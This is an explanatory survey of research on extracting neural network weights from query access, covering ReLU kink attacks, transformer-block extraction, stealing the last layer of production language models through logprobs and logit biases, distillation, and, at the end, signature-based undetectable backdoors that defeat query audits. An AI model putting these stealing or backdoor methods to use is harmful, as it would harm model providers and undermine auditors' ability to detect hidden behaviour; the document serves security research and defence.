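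Berner and colleagues used random target networks, and Fiedler and colleagues used generic ones. None had been trained on a practical task, so these experiments don't show how strongly errors grow in ordinary trained networks. For a tanh network, someone who knows the weights can compute the singular value s from the derivatives of the outputs at the chosen samples, but s gives the growth of errors only among networks with nearly the same weights. Finding the value a is much harder, because it requires searching all other permitted weights for the network that comes closest to matching the samples while computing a different function.

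## Experiments that extract weights from trained networks

Since 2020, researchers have extracted the weights of trained image classifiers with up to 1.6 million parameters. In 2026, researchers also recovered most of the weights of single feed-forward blocks from language models. They had trained or downloaded these networks, so they could compare the extracted weights with the true ones. The assumed access ranges from exact 64-bit outputs to only a class label.

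### Reading weights from kinks

The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers ReLU networks in two stages. The first finds each neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor, and the second finds the sign of that factor. The sign determines which side of the kink the neuron is active on.

In the first stage, the learner searches for kinks along random lines, much as Rolnick and Körding do. It then compares the slopes on both sides of a kink, as in Daniely and Granot's algorithm. For the neuron 3·ReLU(2x_1 − 4x_2 + 1), crossing the kink changes the slope along x_1 by 6 and the slope along x_2 by −12, or by −6 and 12 in the other direction. Either way, the learner finds that the second weight is −2 times the first.

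With several hidden layers, the learner also has to work out which layer each kink belongs to. A first-layer neuron gives the same ratios everywhere along its kink, whereas a later neuron's ratios change as earlier neurons switch on or off. Ratios that recur therefore belong to the first layer. Once the learner has recovered the whole first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs and apply the same method to the next one.

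In later layers, a single point on a neuron's kink gives only some of the neuron's weights. On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any point, and the weights leading from them have no effect there. The learner therefore combines several points on the same neuron's kink. Suppose two points give the partial lists (2, 4, 6, ?) and (?, 2, 3, 5). Where both lists have entries, those in the first are twice those in the second, so the lists probably describe the same neuron. Doubling the second list and merging the two gives (2, 4, 6, 10).

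Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. In 64-bit arithmetic, the measurements give the first layer's weights with an error of about 10^−6. The error grows to about 10^−4 in the second layer, which can make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine the recovered layers, doubling the number of correct bits, before moving on to the next one.

The largest network extracted in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, one output and about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. No extracted weight was off by more than about 1.4 · 10^−9, and the two networks' outputs differed by at most 4 · 10^−8 on any input with pixel values between 0 and 1.

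The deepest target network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters, and extracting it took about 228,000 queries. For a network with 210 parameters, the attack needed about 65,000 queries, compared with about 4 million for Rolnick and Körding's method.

The attack depends on the last digits of the outputs, because it compares outputs at inputs that are very close together. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja stopped the original attack completely by rounding the outputs to multiples of 2^−31, which changed them by about one part in 10^10 on average. But a ReLU network is exactly linear between kinks, so a learner can measure slopes over longer distances, where rounding matters less.

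### Finding the signs

If no layer is wider than the one before it, the learner can often find each neuron's sign directly by changing only that neuron's value, as Daniely and Granot's algorithm does. For other networks, Carlini and colleagues had to search through the combinations of signs, which takes few extra queries but far too much computing time when layers are wide.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced this search with three methods that run in polynomial time. The first solves a system of linear equations. Suppose the learner knows that one neuron computes either ReLU(x_1 − 1) or ReLU(1 − x_1), and another computes either ReLU(x_2 − 1) or ReLU(1 − x_2). At the point (2, 2), the output has slope 3 in the x_1 direction and 0 in the x_2 direction. Only neurons that are on contribute to these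 slopes, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. Since x_1 − 1 and x_2 − 1 are both positive at this point, the first neuron must be ReLU(x_1 − 1) and the second ReLU(1 − x_2).

With more neurons, each direction in which the layer's inputs can vary gives one equation, and each neuron adds one unknown. The method therefore fails if the layer has more neurons than directions. For such layers, the second method makes a small change to the input that moves the chosen neuron's value as much as possible. It then compares how much the output changes when the neuron's value rises and when it falls. Other neurons disturb the comparison, so the learner repeats it at many points and decides the sign statistically. The third method works only for the last hidden layer and finds all of its signs at once from second derivatives.

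Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested sign recovery on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with about 1.2 million parameters. At the time, nobody had carried out the first stage of the attack beyond three layers, so a network this deep had not yet been fully extracted from its outputs.

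After this improvement, the first stage became the slower one. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the two stages and found that the time for the first varied greatly with the random choices the attack makes. Networks with random weights were much faster to extract than networks trained on MNIST, so experiments on random networks can make extraction look faster than it is. Refining the precision took up to 33 times as long as the first stage on MNIST networks, but they showed that the learner can skip it or do it later.

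### More than three layers

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues identified two reasons why the first stage failed in deeper networks (*Navigating the Deep*, 2026). One is a lack of independent equations. If only four neurons in an earlier layer are on at some input, the values that reach later layers can vary in at most four directions near that input. This is too few to determine five or more weights, but the original attack accepted one of the many possible solutions anyway.

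The other problem arises when the learner merges partial lists of weights. Kinks from layers beyond the target layer also produce such lists. If the neurons in between are on and off in the same pattern at two of these kinks, the two lists can be proportional too, and the learner wrongly merges them as parts of a single neuron in the target layer.

With corrections for both problems, Liu and colleagues extracted about 95 percent of the weights in each layer of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers. A network this deep can still be small, though. One of the eight-layer networks in *Navigating the Deep* has only eight neurons in each hidden layer, or about 6,800 parameters. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes very deep networks as still difficult for this method.

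Smooth activations have no kinks, and Carlini and colleagues considered this the one fundamental limit of their attack. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) later extended extraction to smooth activations such as GELU in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. They conclude that neither smoothness nor keeping the activation secret protects a network effectively. But their method needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters.

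### Extraction from class labels alone

Many services return only a class label, which might be "yes" when the network's output is positive and "no" otherwise. The learner can find a point on the boundary between these two classes by repeatedly halving the distance between a "yes" input and a "no" input. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches. For example, if the output is ReLU(x_1) + x_2 − 1, the boundary follows the line x_2 = 1 where x_1 is negative, bends at x_1 = 0, and follows the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 where x_1 is positive.

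With d inputs, a bend has dimension d − 2, one less than the neuron's hyperplane, so a second bend of the same neuron elsewhere on the boundary is generally enough to determine the hyperplane. But if a neuron's kink never meets the boundary, the labels don't reveal where the neuron switches. They can't reveal the scale of the output either, because doubling the output leaves every label the same. Label-only access therefore reveals less than numerical outputs, even with unlimited queries.

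The first attack of this kind, presented at Asiacrypt 2024, needed exponential time to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then gave a polynomial-time attack and used it to extract about one million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with about a thousand neurons. This proof of concept tested every part of the attack. The paper left a complete implementation to future work. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) reduced the time needed to extract some layers of networks that do not widen.

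Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack relies on the learner being able to find suitable points for every neuron, and they argue that the number of queries needed to find them can grow exponentially with the layer's depth. They propose using interactions between neurons in different layers to reach the deeper layers.

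Two papers from September 2026 improve the recovery of signs. Earlier methods combined measurements from hundreds of bends to find the signs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents a more efficient method as part of a complete attack. In *Normal Alignment* (2026), the learner compares the directions of the flat pieces around the bends and uses them to take a vote on each sign. Most of the wrong results occur for neurons where the vote is close. Combining the vote with a label-only version of the linear equations gives all the signs exactly, without a search through combinations.

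The deepest layers are still hard to recover, even when the learner has access to more than labels. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gave the learner gradients, hidden activations and some information about the target's own weights, and used labels only in a later step. On the largest synthetic architecture, the learner recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the activation was ReLU. It recovered between 51 and 57 with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope where ReLU is flat. A leaky neuron always passes on some of the change in its input, whereas a ReLU neuron that is off passes on none, so the learner gets no information about the weights leading to it.

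When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the target's weights in their search for signs, they got more of the signs wrong, but the final copy still agreed with the target on most labels. High agreement on labels is therefore poor evidence that someone has recovered the weights.

### One feed-forward block from Qwen

Many language models use feed-forward blocks with gated units, which multiply two functions of the input. For an input vector x, such a unit computes

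o · SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z).

The vectors g and u each contain one weight per input, and o contains one per output. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, extracted such blocks from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with public weights. Each block has 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and 3,072 hidden units.

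Doubling u and halving o doesn't change the function, so no query can determine their separate lengths. The function depends on o and u only through their product, a rank-one matrix. The length of g does affect the function, because it changes how sharply the gate opens.

The first step resembles the recovery of weights from curvature. The learner estimates the matrix of second derivatives at 64 random points. Each matrix is a combination of two fixed matrices per unit, one of which has rank one and gives the direction of g. The learner then calculates the space that all the estimates share, which has up to 6,144 dimensions, and searches it for rank-one matrices.

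To find the rest, the learner compares the outputs at x and −x. A unit with o = 1, g·x = 2 and u·x = 3 returns about 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x. The sum is 6, the product of g·x and u·x, and the difference is about 4.57. If g has the opposite sign, the outputs are about −0.72 and −5.28, so the sum is −6 but the difference is still about 4.57. In general, flipping the sign of g flips the sign of the sum and leaves the difference unchanged.

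The learner therefore first uses the differences to find the length of g and the product of o and u for every unit. Small inputs reveal only a mixture of the two, so the learner needs large inputs to separate them. Once both quantities are known, the sums give linear equations for the signs.

Measuring second derivatives takes many queries. The base experiment covered 192 of the 1,024 inputs and took about 9.9 million queries. Shi and Fu then added the remaining inputs in stages, which brought the total to about 28.5 million queries for three of the layers. They recovered 128 of the 1,024 outputs, so the result covers about 6.7 million of the block's 9.4 million weights. In six layers, the median relative error of the recovered block's output was between 4 · 10^−8 and 9 · 10^−6. Between 84 and 97 percent of the recovered weights were within one rounding step of the stored values.

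Those experiments ran the block in 64-bit arithmetic. Shi and Fu also ran a block entirely in bfloat16, the 16-bit format used to store Qwen's weights, which has only two or three significant digits. Using 192 inputs and 512 outputs, they reached a median error of 4.6 percent, but only 2.2 percent of the weights were exactly right. Most gate directions were accurate, but the worst was almost perpendicular to its match in the true network, so a small median error does not mean that the learner has found every unit.

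To separate the effect of rounding the output from that of rounding inside the block, Shi and Fu also calculated everything in 64 bits and rounded only the final output. Coarser rounding forced them to compare inputs much further apart, with steps of 5 for bfloat16 outputs instead of 0.003 for 64-bit outputs. At that distance, the differences between outputs no longer measure the curvature at a single point. The median error rose to 8 percent, and the search found only 2,975 candidates for the 3,072 units even after they relaxed its criteria.

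The method also worked in 64-bit arithmetic on a feed-forward block from another small language model, Gemma-3-1B. The block has 6,912 units and uses a different gate activation. Shi and Fu covered all of its 1,152 inputs and outputs, with a median error of 0.5 percent.

All these experiments assume that the learner can choose the block's input vector and see its output vector. In a complete language model, the user chooses text, which the earlier layers turn into the block's input. The later layers then transform the block's output before the user sees anything. Shi and Fu do not show how to work out one block's response from the model's final outputs, and they call this the main open step towards an attack on a complete model.

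### A complete transformer block

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, assume less. Their target block contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, with a normalization step before each part and a connection that adds each part's input to its output. The learner chooses a sequence of vectors and sees only the block's output vector at the last position. The learner must still know the architecture, and the block must not use information about the tokens' positions.

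The learner recovers what Zheng and colleagues call effective matrices. An attention head stores two matrices, Q and K, but its scores depend only on the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix R, replacing Q with QR and K with K(R^−1)ᵀ gives

QR · R^−1Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

If the head has width 32, R has 1,024 freely chosen entries, none of which affect any output. The same applies to the two matrices that produce the head's output. The learner therefore recovers one score matrix and one value matrix for each head, with the scaling factors from the normalization step included. These matrices are enough to compute the block's function exactly, but not to determine the raw factors that its owner stored.

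The extraction separates the parts of the block in four steps:

1. *Find the sum of the value matrices.* The learner uses special inputs that keep the attention weights known, such as sequences of one token. With a gated feed-forward network, the learner compares small inputs x and −x, which almost removes the feed-forward network's contribution.
2. *Recover the feed-forward network.* For a sequence of one token, the learner can now calculate the vector that reaches this network and subtract everything else from the output. This provides the inputs and outputs that Shi and Fu had to assume.
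3. *Separate the attention heads.* With the feed-forward network known, the learner queries a sequence and its negative and solves for the attention output inside the block. Sequences with tokens arranged symmetrically around a centre then show what each head contributes.
4. *Adjust all the matrices together.* The learner refines them so that the recovered block fits the outputs of the complete one.

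In the second step, Zheng and colleagues fit a wider network to the target's outputs at inputs that are far apart, because rounding would overwhelm second derivatives measured on the target itself. For a ReLU target, the fitted network has twice as many neurons as the target, and several of them may share one of the target's hyperplanes. The learner combines those neurons, keeps the most important hyperplanes and uses them as the starting point for training a network of the correct width. For a gated target, the learner calculates the second derivatives of the wider network, whose weights it knows.

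The largest gated block tested had eight heads, 1,024 hidden units, vectors of length 256 and just over a million parameters. Extraction took about 268,000 queries in most number formats and 334,000 in 16-bit floating point. Both counts are lower than the number of parameters, but each query returns 256 numbers. Extraction succeeded in all 72 runs, which covered blocks of five sizes.

The table compares their errors with those from Shi and Fu's experiment with rounded outputs. All values are relative errors, so 0.01 means one percent.

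| Number format | Shi and Fu: trained feed-forward block, only outputs rounded, median error | Zheng and colleagues: complete random blocks, whole calculation in this format, largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0008 | 2.2 · 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | 0.008 | 5.5 · 10^−7 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
| bfloat16 | 0.080 | 0.0082 |

The results on complete blocks look much better, but Zheng and colleagues drew all the weights at random, which made the targets easier. Random weight vectors of this length point in clearly different directions, which helps the learner separate them, while trained units can be much more alike. The method has not yet been tested on a trained model. The Qwen blocks also had three times as many hidden units as the largest random block.

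Extending the method to several blocks is harder because the learner can observe each block only through the others. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that recovers small synthetic transformers with several layers. It requires the final vectors at every position and 128-bit arithmetic, which is more output and more precision than the attack on a single block needs.

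### Training a copy with the same weights

Another approach is to train a second network, the student, on the target's outputs. Normally the student behaves like the target but has different weights. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli et al., 2023) recovers the target's weights by training several students that are wider than the target. The extra width makes it easier to reach a very low error. A student that fits the target almost perfectly must reproduce the target's neurons, while its additional neurons cancel one another or contribute almost nothing. The target's neurons therefore appear in every student, whereas the additional ones vary, so grouping similar neurons from all the students shows which ones to keep.

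This also gives an estimate of the target's width, which most other methods need in advance. Martinelli and colleagues recovered networks trained on MNIST, including one with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. The reconstructed networks had nearly the right number of neurons, and their outputs differed from the target's by about 10^−4. The learner needs the target's class probabilities, not only labels. It also had the target's training data, which Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024) tried to do without in *Sequencing the Neurome*.

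Goldfeder and colleagues train a student with exactly the target's architecture, which Martinelli and colleagues had considered infeasible because training would get stuck. The new method makes this work by choosing the queries carefully. It trains a group of candidate networks on the target's outputs so far, then searches for inputs on which the candidates' outputs differ most. Querying the target on these inputs rules out as many candidates as possible, and the cycle repeats.

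The method relies on the fact that trained networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks. Nearly all trained networks start from random weights with a known distribution, which training then changes in many small steps that reduce an error. Goldfeder and colleagues compare this to image recognition, which only has to deal with plausible photographs, not every possible arrangement of pixels. Their method requires knowing the distribution of the initial weights and how the training data were scaled, but not the data themselves, the optimization method or the length of training.

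Their largest target had 3,072 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 neurons, 100 outputs and 1.6 million parameters. After 5.5 million queries, no weight was off by more than about 10^−4. Their deepest target had five hidden layers, which they count as seven layers by including the input and output. Extracting it took 3.3 million queries, and the largest error was similar. These networks used 32-bit arithmetic, and most errors were far smaller than the maximum.

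For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs, the method also worked with six optimization methods and with training that lasted from 5 to 5,000 passes through the data. Most of these tests took 550,000 queries, while Carlini and colleagues used 3 million for a similar network. But each of its queries returned ten numbers instead of one, and its largest error in the weights was about 40,000 times as large as theirs.

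A network's shape mattered more to reconstruction than its training did. Networks whose layers narrow gradually towards the output were the easiest to reconstruct, even when deep. Reconstruction sometimes failed if the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and was especially difficult if they narrowed and then widened again. When it failed, usually the average error fell for a while but the largest error did not, so a few weights stayed wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues have no theorem that predicts which networks their method can reconstruct.

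### Queries that become a tailored dataset

The kink-based attacks build a dataset tailored to the target network as they run. When they find a kink, they make more queries on both sides of it, so the final inputs depend on where that network switches. For the MNIST network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons, Xia and Xu's construction of a tailored dataset would take 258 · 128 · 784 inputs, or about 25.9 million. A list that avoids the kinks needs at least 100,481 inputs, based on a count of the unknowns. Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million, even though they had to find the kinks first.

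Their 3 million queries are not covered by Xia and Xu's guarantee that no other network of this architecture fits the answers. The researchers knew they had succeeded because they could compare the recovered weights with the originals. Someone without the originals could check the same result by querying the original network with a dataset tailored to the recovered one.

Gaps in the data can also explain the failures in deep layers. If the learner finds no suitable point on a neuron's kink, or if some neuron in the previous layer is off at every point the learner finds, the dataset lacks the samples needed to determine the missing weights.

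Gated transformer blocks are analytic, so almost any 2P + 1 inputs of a fixed length are enough for a block with P parameters, provided the outputs are exact. For the block with just over a million parameters, that is about 2.1 million inputs. Zheng and colleagues needed far fewer because each output is a vector. They chose special inputs to calculate the weights one part at a time and limit the effect of rounding.

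The datasets of Goldfeder and colleagues identify the target in a weaker sense, because the queries distinguish it only from other networks that training is likely to produce. If the architecture had three spare neurons, a network with a narrow hat between the queries would also fit all the answers, but training almost never produces such a hat, so none of the candidates would contain one. If an owner deliberately added a hat to a trained network, the method would probably return the network without it.

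## What outsiders can learn about a deployed model

In the extraction experiments, the learner could submit any vector and usually knew how the network was built. A company that sells access to a language model normally doesn't let users submit arbitrary vectors or tell them how the model was built. Its interface blocks nearly every known method of recovering weights, but outsiders can still learn some facts about the model and copy its behaviour.

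### What a commercial interface withholds

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A table inside the model turns each token into a vector, so the user controls the text but not the vectors. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists text, images, audio and files as the possible contents of a user's message.

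Searching for kinks, measuring curvature and querying X and −X all require freely chosen vectors, so they fail here. The theorem about 2P + 1 inputs holds for almost every list of vectors, but the lists that come from text have measure zero, so they could all be exceptions. If text length is limited, there are finitely many texts, and querying all of them would determine the model's function on those texts, but there are already 10^20 sequences of four tokens, which is too many to query.

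If the service returns only text, the learner must estimate probabilities by repeating the same query. For a probability near one half, a standard error of 0.0001 takes 25 million samples, so getting the 16 digits that many attacks rely on is impractical. Attacks that use only class labels need less information from each output, but the learner must still be able to choose input vectors freely.

Text also carries a limited amount of information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 · 10^12 bits, so identifying its weights among all possible settings takes roughly 96 billion tokens of answers, however well the learner chooses the questions. A learner who can rule out most settings beforehand, for example because training would never produce them, may need fewer.

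Queries also cost money, and the provider can record them. The 2020 attack on an MNIST network used about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, attacking a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 210 billion queries.

Finally, the provider keeps the architecture secret, which alone rules out exact recovery for ReLU networks with unrestricted inputs. For smooth activations, an overestimate of the size would be enough, but the learner must still know what kind of network it is. The service may also use more than one fixed network. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that OpenAI's service could return several slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

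In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) gave five reasons why earlier attacks could not recover deployed language models: token inputs, activations other than ReLU, components such as attention, the size of the models and the limited precision of their outputs. They therefore started from the output end of the model and recovered only its last layer. Researchers have since handled other activations and attention in isolated blocks, but token inputs, size and limited precision remain obstacles.

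### How output scores reveal the last layer

A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits, with perhaps 4,096 entries compared with 100,000, so the logits cannot vary independently.

Suppose the hidden vector has two entries, a and b, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the logits are

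(a, b, a + b, a − b).

The hidden vector (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3, 1), and (0, 4) gives (0, 4, 4, −4). Every other output is a combination of these two. An outsider who collects many outputs will find only two independent ones and can conclude that the hidden vector has two entries.

The same count works for real models. Rounding makes it slightly less clear, so the outsider computes the singular values of a matrix of outputs and looks for a sharp drop. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden width is 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden width is 768, they found it at 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

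The outputs also determine W up to a linear change. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W with WG and h with G^−1h leaves every logit the same, so G cannot be recovered from the outputs alone. In most models a normalization step fixes the length of h, which puts the hidden vectors on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid narrows G down to a rotation, which always remains unknown because rotating the sphere maps it to itself.

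Carlini and colleagues knew of no service that returned complete logits. In early 2024, however, OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which could lift any token into the top five. Suppose adding 20 to one token's logit gives it a log probability of −0.5, while an unbiased reference token has −12.5. The biased logit is 12 above the reference token's, so the original logit is 8 below it. Each query compares four tokens with the reference in this way.

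With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, and did not attempt it.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same leak independently. They analyzed nearly 6,000 outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which gave an estimate of the model's width. Faulty outputs can only raise this estimate, and designers often choose powers of two, so they guessed a width of 4,096. Known models of that width had about 7 billion parameters, but models that use only some of their parameters for each token can be much larger at the same width.

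### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, but in June 2025 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues) still described OpenAI's interface as offering biases and the log probability of the most likely token. An outsider can use these to find any token's log probability by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token.

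According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by July 2026 most commercial providers no longer accepted biases and returned a log probability only for the token the model had produced. OpenAI's rules vary by model. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports receiving log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off.

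The 2024 attack doesn't work without biases, but Ellis and colleagues found a much more expensive way to estimate the width. Their method, NightVision, sends 20,000 prompts and samples the next token up to a million times for each. The prompts mix scripts, emoji and mathematical symbols, so many different tokens have a reasonable chance of coming next. Some tokens appear at least once after nearly every prompt. The log probabilities of these tokens form a table with one row per prompt and one column per token, and the table's singular values indicate the width.

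NightVision estimates the depth from response times. For long prompts, the response time is roughly proportional to the product of the number of layers, the hidden width and the square of the prompt's length. The learner finds the constant of proportionality by timing models of known depth, then solves for the target's depth. Width and depth together give a rough parameter count.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models that they ran themselves. The estimated width was exact for 4 of them and within 10 percent for 12, and its average error was 23 percent. Estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about half on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100 percent for smaller ones. The method used a median of about 4 · 10^11 tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. The part that relies on timing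 may work less well on a commercial service, whose hardware and workload the outsider does not know.

Removing biases takes away a feature that customers can use, for example, to block unwanted words. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also describe a decoy that adds random numbers to the hidden vector and matching weights to the last layer, which makes GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

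### When rounding helps the outsider

A service that still accepts logit biases can leak information even if it returns no probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic the outputs cannot reveal that number. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal it.

The 32-bit numbers that a computer can store are spaced more widely above each power of two than below it. Just below 32 they are 2^−19 apart, and just above 32 they are 2^−18 apart. Now compare two models whose two highest logits are (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. The outsider adds 2 to the first logit and 4 + 3 · 2^−21 to the second:

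- In the first model the sums are 32 and 32 + 3 · 2^−21. The second sum rounds down to 32, which gives a tie. If the model settles ties in favour of the first token, it returns that token.
- In the second model the sums are 31.875 and 31.875 + 3 · 2^−21. Here the numbers are closer together, so the second sum rounds up to 31.875 + 2^−19, and the model returns the second token.

The chosen token distinguishes two models that have identical probabilities. Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries, if the learner knows roughly how large the logits are and the model gives the same scores each time. The method succeeded every time they tested it, on 128 inputs to a small Qwen model with three widely used programs for running language models. In a separate experiment, they used only chosen tokens to recover the complete last layer of a small trained model, up to an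 invertible matrix.

The proposed remedy is for the program to subtract the largest logit from all the others before it adds the biases. This removes the common number before rounding can reveal it.

### Weights that no input reaches

An outsider who has complete logits and has recovered the last layer up to a rotation can also calculate the hidden vectors that enter it, up to the same rotation. The natural next step is to try to recover the layer before it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much of that earlier layer may be invisible to the outsider.

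If a neuron computes tanh(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2) and every input that reaches it has x_2 = 0, the weight a_2 has no effect. Khilar's toy model has the same problem on a larger scale. Its first layer has 32 neurons with 64 weights each, or 2,048 in all, but the vectors that reach the layer vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. Each neuron's weights along the other 56 directions can take any value, which leaves 32 · 56 = 1,792 free parameters, or 87.5 percent of the layer. Khilar changed them by a large amount, and the outputs stayed the same to within about 10^−14.

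The outputs do contain some evidence of the 8 directions. Counting independent outputs gives 40 because the tanh neurons bend the 8-dimensional set of inputs into a curved surface that extends in 40 directions. But a small piece of the surface is nearly flat, and Khilar estimated 7 to 8 dimensions from such pieces. An outsider could use the difference between the two counts to detect a narrow nonlinear layer that the ordinary attack misses.

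Khilar concludes that the attack stops at the last layer because of unreachable weights. These weights are one reason nobody can recover all the original weights, but they cannot prevent anyone from copying the function, because they do not affect it. In the toy model, only the other 256 first-layer parameters affect the outputs. Someone who wants a working copy has to find these, and the main obstacles are the limited interface and the nonlinearity of the layers.

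The toy model's inputs also lie exactly in the subspace spanned by 8 directions. In a trained model, the vectors may leave such a subspace slightly, and the otherwise unreachable weights then have a small effect on the outputs, which rounding may erase. Which weights are unreachable also depends on what the interface accepts. The corner pixels in MNIST images are black, so the weights on these pixels have no effect on the outputs for ordinary digits, but an outsider can submit an image with bright corners. Outsiders can't choose the inputs to layers inside a deep model this freely. In the transformer block that Zheng and colleagues studied, normalization keeps the input of the feed-forward network inside a ball, so a ReLU neuron whose kink lies outside the ball never switches between active and inactive.

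### Copying behaviour without the weights

Someone who wants the model's abilities does not need its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another, the student, on the answers. The student only has to agree with the original on the inputs that matter to its users. This goal is of the weaker kind, for which average-case guarantees exist.

Most of the obstacles to recovering weights do not affect distillation. The student's developer wants to query the model on ordinary text anyway, sampled answers are suitable training data, and the student can have a different architecture. A provider can protect the last layer by removing log probabilities and biases, but the answers alone are enough for distillation. The remaining obstacles are the cost of the queries and the risk that the provider notices them.

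The available figures on the scale of distillation come from the companies that complain about it. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek was responsible. DeepSeek acknowledged in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model R1 that its web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

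In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, writing that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies using network addresses, request metadata and similar evidence. Outsiders cannot check this evidence from the statement, and the number of exchanges does not show how much any of the companies' models gained from them.

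If each of the reported 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, they would contain 16 billion tokens in total, about a sixth of the number needed to identify the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters. That would still be a very large dataset for training a student model on selected skills such as programming.

Providers can make distillation harder by limiting how much each account can ask, looking for suspicious patterns and withholding the model's reasoning steps. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Carlini and colleagues point out that limits per account require the provider to recognise when one customer is using many accounts, and that attackers have often evaded systems for detecting malicious queries. No limit can remove the problem completely,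 because a competitor can pose as a customer and get the same useful answers.

### What an audit by queries can exclude

An auditor who can only query a model may be unable to tell whether it ever behaves harmfully. In a ReLU network, the harmful behaviour may occur only within a hat, a narrow bump in the network's output, between the tested inputs. Language models have no such gaps because their inputs are discrete, but they have far more possible inputs than anyone can test. If a particular 20-token phrase triggers the behaviour, it is one of about 10^100 possible phrases of that length.

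Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model can exploit this deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret change to the input switches on. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which a person can create only with a secret key but anyone can check with a public one. The altered model works as follows:

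1. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature.
2. It checks whether the signature is valid for that message.
3. If the signature is valid, the model returns the output that the attacker wants. If not, it returns the same output as the original model.

To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester must forge a signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time tester can do this, even if it chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The owner of the secret key can add a valid signature to almost any input by changing it slightly.

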